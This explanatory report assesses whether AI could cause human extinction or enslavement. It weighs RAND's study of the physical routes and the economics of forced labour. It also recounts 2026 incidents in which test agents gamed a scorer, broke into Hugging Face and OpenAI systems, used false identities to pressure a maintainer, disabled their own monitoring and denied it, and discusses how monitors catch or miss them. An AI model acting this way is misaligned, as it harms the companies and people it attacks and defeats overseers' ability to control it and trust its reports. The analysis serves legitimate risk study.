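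*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* estimates a 5 per cent chance of such a disaster by 2070. A commenter objected that being 95 per cent sure it won't happen seemed overconfident, but being unsure about the future is not a reason to expect disaster in particular. Carlsmith lists reasons his estimate could be too high or too low, including that detailed pictures of the distant future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it. When he tried lower and higher values for each condition, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

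The number is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the danger. It also refers to humans permanently losing power, which they might survive. An estimate of extinction would require multiplying it by the chance that the machines would then kill everyone.

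## By what physical means an AI could kill everyone

An AI system that set out to kill everyone would need a physical way to do it, and that method would have to reach all 8.3 billion people. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of the possible methods, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer gives his own account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

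Vermeer and his colleagues set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. Vermeer was sceptical about AI extinction before he began. He also doubted that forecasts of its probability, which often fall between 0 and 10 per cent by 2100, were much use to governments.

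The team examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and gases that heat the planet. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis that an AI could not kill everyone. Failing to find one for any of these three methods could support the hypothesis only weakly, because an AI might use a fourth.

### Nuclear weapons

According to the study, an AI might bring about a nuclear war in three ways. A government might give it a role in nuclear decisions, it might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor readings, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the researchers thought existing safeguards prevented this "at present", but they warned that this could change.

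Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, made a similar point about safeguards in a September 2026 story carried by Scripps News. Nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, so an AI could not just log in remotely. She cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities after someone brought it in on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that an isolated network is still vulnerable to people with physical access to it.

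Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even if an AI got past these safeguards and launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. Even if the AI chose the targets that would burn best, the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's finding that there is "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

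More recently, in October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reached a different conclusion. It named nuclear famine and the malicious use of AI as threats that could end humanity within 75 years, though it considered both unlikely (described in UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*). The commission compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that might be lost. That is a good way to show how terrible a nuclear war would be, but it does not explain how famine would kill everyone. RAND's verdict seems better supported, since the famine studies find that more than a billion people would still have food even after the largest war.

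### Gases that heat the planet

Vermeer's team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of certain gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. Each year the world makes more plastic than that by mass, and emits about a hundred times as much carbon dioxide. The gases can be made in factories in large quantities and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team did not think an AI could end the species by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles.

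Of the three methods, this one comes closest to a complete mechanism for extinction. The heat would reach every island and valley, so the attacker would not have to find the survivors. The study called it a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, but added that it was unclear how AI would help cause it. A government or a large company would face much the same task as an AI.

Such a release would be very hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was producing a banned ozone-destroying gas, after they detected about 13,000 extra tonnes entering the air each year. Others later traced much of it to eastern China. Releasing 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean 30 million tonnes a year, more than 2,000 times as much. An AI would have to keep the factories running after scientists had detected the gas, which it could probably do only if it already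 had great power over governments.

### Disease and the last five thousand people

The researchers could not tell whether engineered diseases were likely to cause human extinction, but would not rule it out. They thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world.

Killing nearly everyone in a population of 8.3 billion would still leave many people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

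| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

A disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.7 million to leave fewer than 5,000 people, and humanity would still not be extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population too small to reproduce from one that has already died out, and point out that anyone arguing for extinction has to explain how the first leads to the second.

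The share of people a disease kills depends on how many it infects as well as how deadly it is. If *N* is the population, *c* the share who catch the disease and *f* the share of those who die, the number of survivors is

*N*(1 − *cf*).

If one person in a thousand never catches the disease, 8.3 million people survive, even if it kills everyone who does catch it (*f* = 1).

This is why isolated communities are the main obstacle. Some people already live far from everyone else, and others would cut themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening. Tuvalu, a Pacific island country of about 11,000 people, had no outbreak of covid-19 until 2022, and a disease that kills nearly everyone would frighten people much more than covid-19 did. An AI would therefore have to find the isolated groups and kill them some other way.

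The study considers whether an attacker might combine methods, using one to kill the people another had missed. Two independent methods that each spared one person in 1,300 would together spare about one in 1.7 million, but real methods would not be independent. A remote island that escapes a disease because nobody visits it is also an unlikely target for bombing. The study's stronger point about combinations is that a small surviving population, without industry or medicine, would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

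### Four things the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to have extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that do the killing, such as weapons or chemical factories.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
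- It would have to keep itself running after the people who maintained it were dead.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. No present system seems to have them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

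The last capability on RAND's list looks furthest away. In a pandemic that killed most people, power stations and data centres would almost certainly stop, shutting down the AI long before it had found the last survivors. To keep running, it would first need robots to replace the people who operate them. Soares told Scripps News that robots able to build power stations, factories and more robots would amount to a new mechanical form of life. He thinks people might pass the point of no return without noticing. But Elon Musk, whose plans Soares had in mind, has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling a humanoid robot, and robots that build one another are a harder goal. A robot economy would also be hard to overlook, so people should have some warning before an AI could do without human workers.

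It is more doubtful that the first capability is always required. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, and this is surely true of a plan that involves hunting down survivors. But extinction might not require intent if people died as a side effect of an AI's expanding industry. The RAND researchers found that it does because they looked at weapons, which someone has to use deliberately.

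The intent to kill everyone could also come from a human attacker. In RAND's disease scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack using AI. Stuart Russell thinks human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two, though he was thinking of something like a terrorist attack (Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*). Most attackers want their own side to survive, and a group that wanted everyone dead would need members willing to keep searching for survivors after their own society had collapsed.

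### If the AI is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), that RAND's researchers looked at the wrong stage. It says that those who seize power usually kill only enough people to make the rest give up. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI might need to kill even fewer people if it manipulated what people believed, or stole money and hired them.

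Once an AI had control, it would have no deadline. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or get a small group to make weapons under some pretext. It could also act much more slowly, by keeping births so low that the population shrank by 1 per cent a year. Fewer than 5,000 people would then be left after about 1,400 years, without any need for violence. Isolated communities would also be less of an obstacle. If 10,000 groups were in hiding and the AI found half of the remaining ones every decade, only about one would be left after 130 years.

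A commenter on the reply objected that this changes the question, because the RAND team had deliberately limited itself to methods that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of the study. But when Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard, he means hard for an attacker whom people are still free to resist, which matters to readers who take comfort from his conclusion. The Observatory's argument removes most of the difficulty by assuming that the AI has already won.

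How strongly that assumption supports the argument depends on whether control would be permanent. The Dutch surrendered quickly but were free again five years later because powerful countries outside the occupied territory defeated Germany. If an AI controlled only part of the world, people elsewhere might defeat it too. If it controlled the whole world, there would be no one outside to do so, and the question would be whether it had any reason to kill people who were no longer a threat.

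### The laboratory objection

Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks people who warn of extinction give too little attention to the practical work involved. In the Scripps News story, he compared making a dangerous virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. He said that if a good design were enough, inventing new drugs would be easy.

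Xing also pointed out that chemical weapons are rare even though plans for them are available online. He credited laws, police and controls on supplies. An AI would meet the same obstacles if it tried to take over a laboratory or equip one of its own.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI would not need its own laboratory. Researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick a researcher into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI could use an automated laboratory with no people in it.

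Larsen's answer deals with the AI's lack of hands, but not with Xing's point about failed experiments. A scientist who has been fooled still has to get the virus to work, and an AI that had never seen the results would be guessing. The AI might learn from experiments by many scientists, but that would take time and give people more chances to notice. Soares's automated laboratory would make the work easier to hide, though people would have to build and supply it without checking what it was doing.

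Designing viruses, at least, seems to be getting easier. According to *How would AI kill all humans?*, a CNA commentary from September 2026, researchers at Stanford University used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a commercial laboratory then made. This is evidence that AI can design working viruses, but it doesn't show that AI can design one that spreads among people and kills nearly all of them, which is much harder.

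Xing's comparison with chemical weapons is also of limited reassurance, because a disease spreads by itself and a single failure of control might be enough to start a pandemic. Police can prevent most of the harm from chemical weapons by keeping quantities small, since the weapons kill only where someone uses them. Still, neither Larsen nor Soares explained how the disease would reach people who had isolated themselves, so even if both are right about the laboratory, their answers describe how a catastrophe could start but not how it would kill everyone.

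### Whether anyone has to name the method

Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, but soon afterwards admitted that it was very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Russell thinks this is to be expected. He told the news agency AFP that if you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, they probably could not give you all the right answers.

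Critics find this kind of argument unfair. The CNA commentary calls it a catch-22, since only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do, and compares it to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Khlaaf says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious ones. Xing calls an appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for laws.

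Russell is right that failing to name a method does not prove there isn't one. Before 1933 even a good physicist would have had trouble explaining how a single bomb could destroy a city. But the comparison assumes that AI will one day be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, which is part of what the critics dispute. It also fits any claim about a superintelligence equally well, because chimpanzees that cannot foresee how humans would kill them also cannot foresee what would stop humans from doing it.

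People also know a good deal of physics, which chimpanzees don't. Limits on energy and materials, like those that ruled out igniting the atmosphere, also apply to methods nobody has thought of. Russell mentions that a future AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere by some means beyond human understanding. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth would use about a thousandth of it. An AI might know chemistry that people don't, but it would still need something for the rest of the oxygen to combine with, and a way to move it all. That would be an enormous industrial project, which people could see and might be able to stop.

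Such limits rule out some fast and secret methods but not all methods, as the heat-trapping gases show. Sienicki and Sienicki note that in searches like RAND's, blocking an essential step reduces the danger from one route, but nobody can judge the total danger without looking at the other routes. Vermeer's team examined three routes and found one implausible, one uncertain and one physically possible but hard to carry out. This is some evidence that extinction is difficult to cause, because the team would probably have found an easy method sooner than a hard one. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who is better than the researchers at finding methods.

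The lack of a known method therefore weakens the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone more than the claim that it could. Soares says that extinction is the most likely outcome, and that the AI he fears could start from almost nothing and end up with weapons more advanced than ours. Someone who cannot describe how this would happen may still have good reasons to think it is possible, but to call it likely, they have to rely almost entirely on their view of how capable such a machine would be.

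Some precautions would help against any of the methods RAND studied. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain danger. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and considers it irresponsible. Vermeer's first three measures would be worth taking even if no AI ever turned against people, since humans could misuse the same weapons, gases and diseases.

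## What AI agents have done outside their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, but hundreds of them did so for more than two days. Earlier evidence that AI might act against people's wishes came mostly from staged experiments, whereas this attack was on a real company.

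Incidents like this are evidence about whether training produces the intended goals and whether AI systems seek power as instrumental convergence predicts. The argument for an AI takeover depends on both, but these incidents can't show what a superintelligence would do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the others. But many of the tasks had no solution. The test's designers estimate that the specified weakness is useless against 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs.

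On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found the request and replied, and the agents began using the service as a message board. Two researchers from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling them, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

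The agents had little need to steal answers, because some of them had already worked out how to produce the flags and had told the rest. But they believed that the program scoring the test would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

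OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both accounts describe the agents as trying to cheat on a test. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many of the agents wrote, in the reasoning they produced as they worked, that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another objected to causing unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead after one of the others posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that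 tried.

The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation also covered events only up to 13 July. The independent findings about motive therefore do not cover the next six days, when, according to OpenAI, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

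### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had found a fourth case by September. The same month, it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*.

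The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real systems in 10 of 122 test runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating these results as a failure rate for ordinary products, because the Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards.

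In the most serious of these runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The Institute then replayed the episode to find out why, and published the results in October. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers repeatedly edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 attacked just as often. It would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out, or wrongly argue that the target was simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real, and the Institute calls this pattern motivated reasoning.

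When Anthropic also ran replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The gap might mean better training can largely prevent such behaviour. It might also mean the problem grows with ability, since the Institute saw less motivated reasoning in Anthropic's less capable models.

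OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in the autumn. They involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them critical, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that in October two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work and one then denied it, which OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain.

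Nobody has a reliable total for these incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of them, though many may prove trivial. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents, a claim no court has tested. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem (both in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

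### Power, hostility and control over people

The Hugging Face agents collected access for general use. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed an interest in credentials or shared infrastructure beyond what their own task required. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their task and looked for anything that might help what they called the "collective". This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, because nobody had given them the goal of gathering access.

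The agents seem to have been interested in the access only while it was useful for the test. The agent that organised much of the cheating sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and ExploitGym. When they found none, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted lasting power would have had reason to keep what the group had gained.

Many agents also willingly ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot would resist being switched off, but the two behaviors are compatible. Survival is useful to such a system only while it can still help with the goal, and many of these agents believed they had already lost any chance of passing. Some handed their notes to agents with more time left, so the project continued without them.

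There was little sign of hostility. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune (2026)). One agent decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart the company's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. This is only slightly reassuring, because the argument that machines could take over does not depend on their being hostile.

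Mythos 5's use of false identities comes closest to an attempt to control a person. It was a form of what Bales calls power-over, but the aim was to get one person to approve one piece of code. The Hugging Face agents considered emailing a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea after one of them objected that this would be manipulation. Neither case resembles an attempt to govern people or make them work.

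Two other incidents are harder to explain as cheating on a task. In one, which OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The important question is whether the agent used its freedom for anything beyond its assignment. In the other, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but is not sure.

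Most of this evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote. Mythos 5's justifications often contradicted its actions, so written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts. The agents stated no wish for power, which is some evidence that they had none, but that evidence would be stronger if researchers could check it in another way.

### Whether people could stop the agents

People regained control of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems, but slowly. The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, and nothing suggests anyone was trying to end the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

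OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Monitoring has since improved. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new system, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. An incident is easier to catch when its details are already known, but the system also flagged a new escape in September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports both results. But OpenAI took months to discover or disclose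 the two critical incidents it reported in October.

The July agents were also easier to detect than they might have been, because they rarely wrote about hiding from people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsified entries, but these were experiments in fooling the scorer. Monitoring that reads an agent's reasoning would work less well against an agent that expected people to read it.

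### An early pattern or a faulty set-up

Many security specialists treat the incidents as failures of ordinary precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and ITPro finds that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. The July set-up was bad because OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let some run for days, and left out safeguards that it uses for customers. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

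In the two best-studied cases, the agents could recognise the limits, but the limits had too little influence on what they did. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of bounds, and Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack after agreeing that it would do harm. Some other accidents may have happened because, as the security executive Paul Cragg told ITPro, such systems do not reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted.

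This supports the claim that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then rewarded them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation would have contained the agents without changing what they tried to do.

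Some researchers see these events as the start of the pattern that the takeover argument predicts. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one. Stuart Russell says that significant losses of control are already happening, and that agents took over a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI's account is much narrower and describes one research cluster, but that cluster ran the virtual machines in which the company kept its agents.

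The attack also weakens LeCun's hope that friendly AI systems would protect people from hostile ones. Most of the agents that could have reported the attack joined it, and none alerted anyone. But nearly all of them were copies of one model with the same kind of task, so their behavior is weak evidence that a rival company's system assigned to guard against attacks would do the same.

Agents that behave this way are becoming more capable. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was authorised, with no human defenders and the models' safeguards turned off. A mistake in the network also gave the models an easier start than intended (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)). OpenAI describes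 the research model behind the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a similar swarm of newer agents could probably do more damage.

Even so, hacking falls far short of the four capabilities that RAND thinks an AI would need to cause extinction. The incidents support modest versions of the first two of Thorstad's three claims about power, because access helped the agents with their goals and many of them sought it. They provide hardly any evidence for the third claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

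Models may also behave differently in tests than in real work. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that OpenAI found models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Models that reasoned most about how people were evaluating them heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Some test results may therefore exaggerate the danger, although tests would understate it if a model behaved well only when it noticed it was being tested.

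If the set-up is the main problem, incidents should become rare as companies apply full safeguards to their tests and stop rewarding cheating, even as agents become more capable. Continued break-ins under those conditions would be evidence against that explanation. The most worrying evidence would be an agent that kept its access after its task ended and hid that access from people so it could use it later.

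## Whether machines would keep humans as forced labour

International law defines forced labour as work that people have not volunteered for and do under threat of a penalty. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. All of them were forced to work by other humans. The AI agents that broke into company networks in 2026 did not try to force anyone to work for them, so the prediction that machines will enslave people still has no example to support it. A convincing case for it would need to include a reason why machines would want human labour.

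### Butler's stokers and Čapek's robots

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people were becoming the machines' slaves, because every year more people spent their lives tending them. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would depend on humans for fuel and repairs. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar makes a similar case and persuades his country to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Another scholar answers that machines are only extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies.

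Butler's machines never threaten anyone, and "slavery" here means dependence on them. A stoker shovels coal into a steam engine because its human owner pays him, and the owner takes the profit.

In *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, the machines are the slaves. A factory makes artificial workers called robots, from the Czech word *robota*, the unpaid labour that serfs owed their lord. Fair Observer's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* points out that their enslavement gives them an understandable motive for rebelling. They kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then demand that he rediscover the lost formula for making robots, which they cannot work out themselves.

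Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, presented enslavement as a real possibility in *March of the Machines* (1997). He imagined a world in 2050 run by machines more intelligent than people, which kept some humans as labourers.

### Working animals, pets and willing servants

Tim Coulson, a zoologist at the University of Oxford, put forward a new version of this idea in *The European* in November 2026. Hohmann's *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'* reproduces parts of it from a newspaper report. Coulson thinks AI would still need people to maintain its data centres and power supply and to build new machines, so "it would be daft to wipe us out". In his scenario, people would first rely on AI for dull everyday tasks. The AI would then start asking them to do things it could not do itself, and eventually it would give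 the orders. Coulson describes this as a fear in the quoted passages, although the headline presents it as a prediction.

Coulson calls the process domestication. It would not have to be deliberate, because people seem to have started turning wolves into dogs without a plan, by chasing the aggressive ones away. An evolutionary biologist uses this example in Daily Maverick (2025) to ask how AI might change human evolution, and admits that any such forecast could easily be wrong. Breeding tamer wolves took many generations, so to domesticate people in that sense, AI would have to influence for centuries which people had children. Coulson seems to mean a habit of dependence, which is less biological and might form within one lifetime.

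Not all domesticated animals work. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) compares people under AI to his two dogs, which are well fed, get good healthcare and do no chores. Jones's dogs differ from Coulson's farm animals in that their owner doesn't need their labour. Farmers kept oxen to pull ploughs, and most who could afford tractors stopped keeping them.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks an AI that wanted human labour would not have to force anyone. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he imagines an only moderately intelligent AI that tricks people into believing it serves them. It gets them to build power stations and chip factories, put it in charge of their weapons, and mine rare earths because the work is "too messy for robots". Stock observes that people are already doing all of this. He doesn't expect doomsday, and the passage is partly a joke.

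The joke uses "serve" in two senses. An engineer who designs AI chips helps AI to spread, but she draws a salary, can resign, and works for a company whose owners want to make money. Farmers have likewise helped wheat to spread over much of the world without being controlled by it. Stock's example still counts against enslavement, because if people will build whatever an AI needs in return for wages and useful products, the AI gains little by forcing them to work.

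### The human power plant

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and use their bodies for energy. Coulson wrote that the film might be "at risk of becoming a documentary", and the report that Hohmann reproduces describes people on treadmills, rowing machines and exercise bikes connected to the electricity grid. Simple arithmetic can test the part of the claim about energy.

A reasonably fit adult might generate 75 watts by pedalling for eight hours a day, which averages 25 watts over 24 hours. The research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Powering it would take about 38 million riders, roughly the population of Poland. Each rider would produce 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, worth six cents at a price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

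The riders would also need food. A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day supplies energy at an average rate of 121 watts, nearly five times what each rider would put back. Burning that food in a power station with 35 per cent efficiency would yield about 42 watts. The riders would actually need more food than this, because muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into motion. Pedalling alone would take about 2,000 kilocalories a day, bringing each rider's total nearer to 4,000. One square metre of solar panel in a sunny place averages about 40 watts, more than a rider would supply.

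The pods would do even worse, because a heat engine can convert only part of its heat into electricity, and the maximum share depends on the temperature difference between its hot and cold sides. With skin at 34°C and a room at 20°C, or 307 and 293 degrees above absolute zero, the maximum is (307 − 293)/307, which is less than 5 per cent. A person who gave off 121 watts of heat would therefore supply less than 6 watts of electricity. The machines in the film also have a form of nuclear fusion, so they would not need the people.

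Better technology would not make the idea practical. The energy in food comes from sunlight, or from fuel if the food is grown under lamps, and machines could use either directly.

### When force pays

Machines might have more reason to want human work than human energy. In his 1970 paper *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, the economist Evsey Domar asked when masters gain from using force. Where good land is free, workers can leave and farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them almost everything they produce. He can live off their work only if somebody stops them from leaving. Domar's main example was Russia, where the state tied peasants to estates in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, while conquest was opening up large areas of new farmland. Where land is scarce and workers are plentiful, wages are low, and a landowner who hires workers avoids the expense of holding them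 captive.

The Black Death does not fit this neatly. It killed so many people that labour became scarce across western Europe, yet serfdom in England declined afterwards. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered an explanation in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In simplified form, a worker in their model accepts an employer's terms if

*w* − *c* ≥ *u* − *g*,

where *w* is the expected pay, *c* is what the effort costs the worker, *u* is what the worker could get elsewhere, and *g* is the harm the employer threatens for refusing. A bigger threat lets the employer demand more work for less pay, but guards and weapons cost money. When labour is scarce, each worker's output is worth more, which makes force more profitable. Scarcity can also raise *u*, for instance because towns compete for workers, and this makes force less profitable. Serfdom may therefore have grown in eastern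 Europe and shrunk in England because the balance between the two effects was different.

These three economists wrote about human masters, so applying their reasoning to machines is this report's own extension. It assumes an AI that compares costs as an employer does. Such an AI could hire a worker for *w*, run a robot to do the same job for *r*, or keep a slave at a cost of *s* for food and shelter plus *k* for guarding. Forced labour is the cheapest choice only if *s* + *k* is less than both *w* and *r*.

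Once a robot costs less to run than a person costs to feed, *r* is below *s*, and even a slave who never resisted would be a waste of money. Before that point, robots make human work less valuable, which is a reason not to use force, but they also take away other jobs, and people with nowhere else to go are easier to coerce. AI would also reduce *k*, because cameras and software can watch thousands of workers at once. On this reasoning, the risk of forced labour would be highest when surveillance was already cheap but robots were still expensive.

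### A wage that nobody can live on

Another argument is that machines would always gain by trading with people, so people would not need protection from cheap robots. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, as long as computing power was limited. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up least.

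Suppose a robot can clean ten rooms or write 100 pages of software in an hour, while a person can clean two rooms or write one page. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten pages for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only half a page. If the person does the cleaning and the robot's owner pays, say, the value of two pages per room, both are better off. This remains true however much better the robot becomes at writing software.

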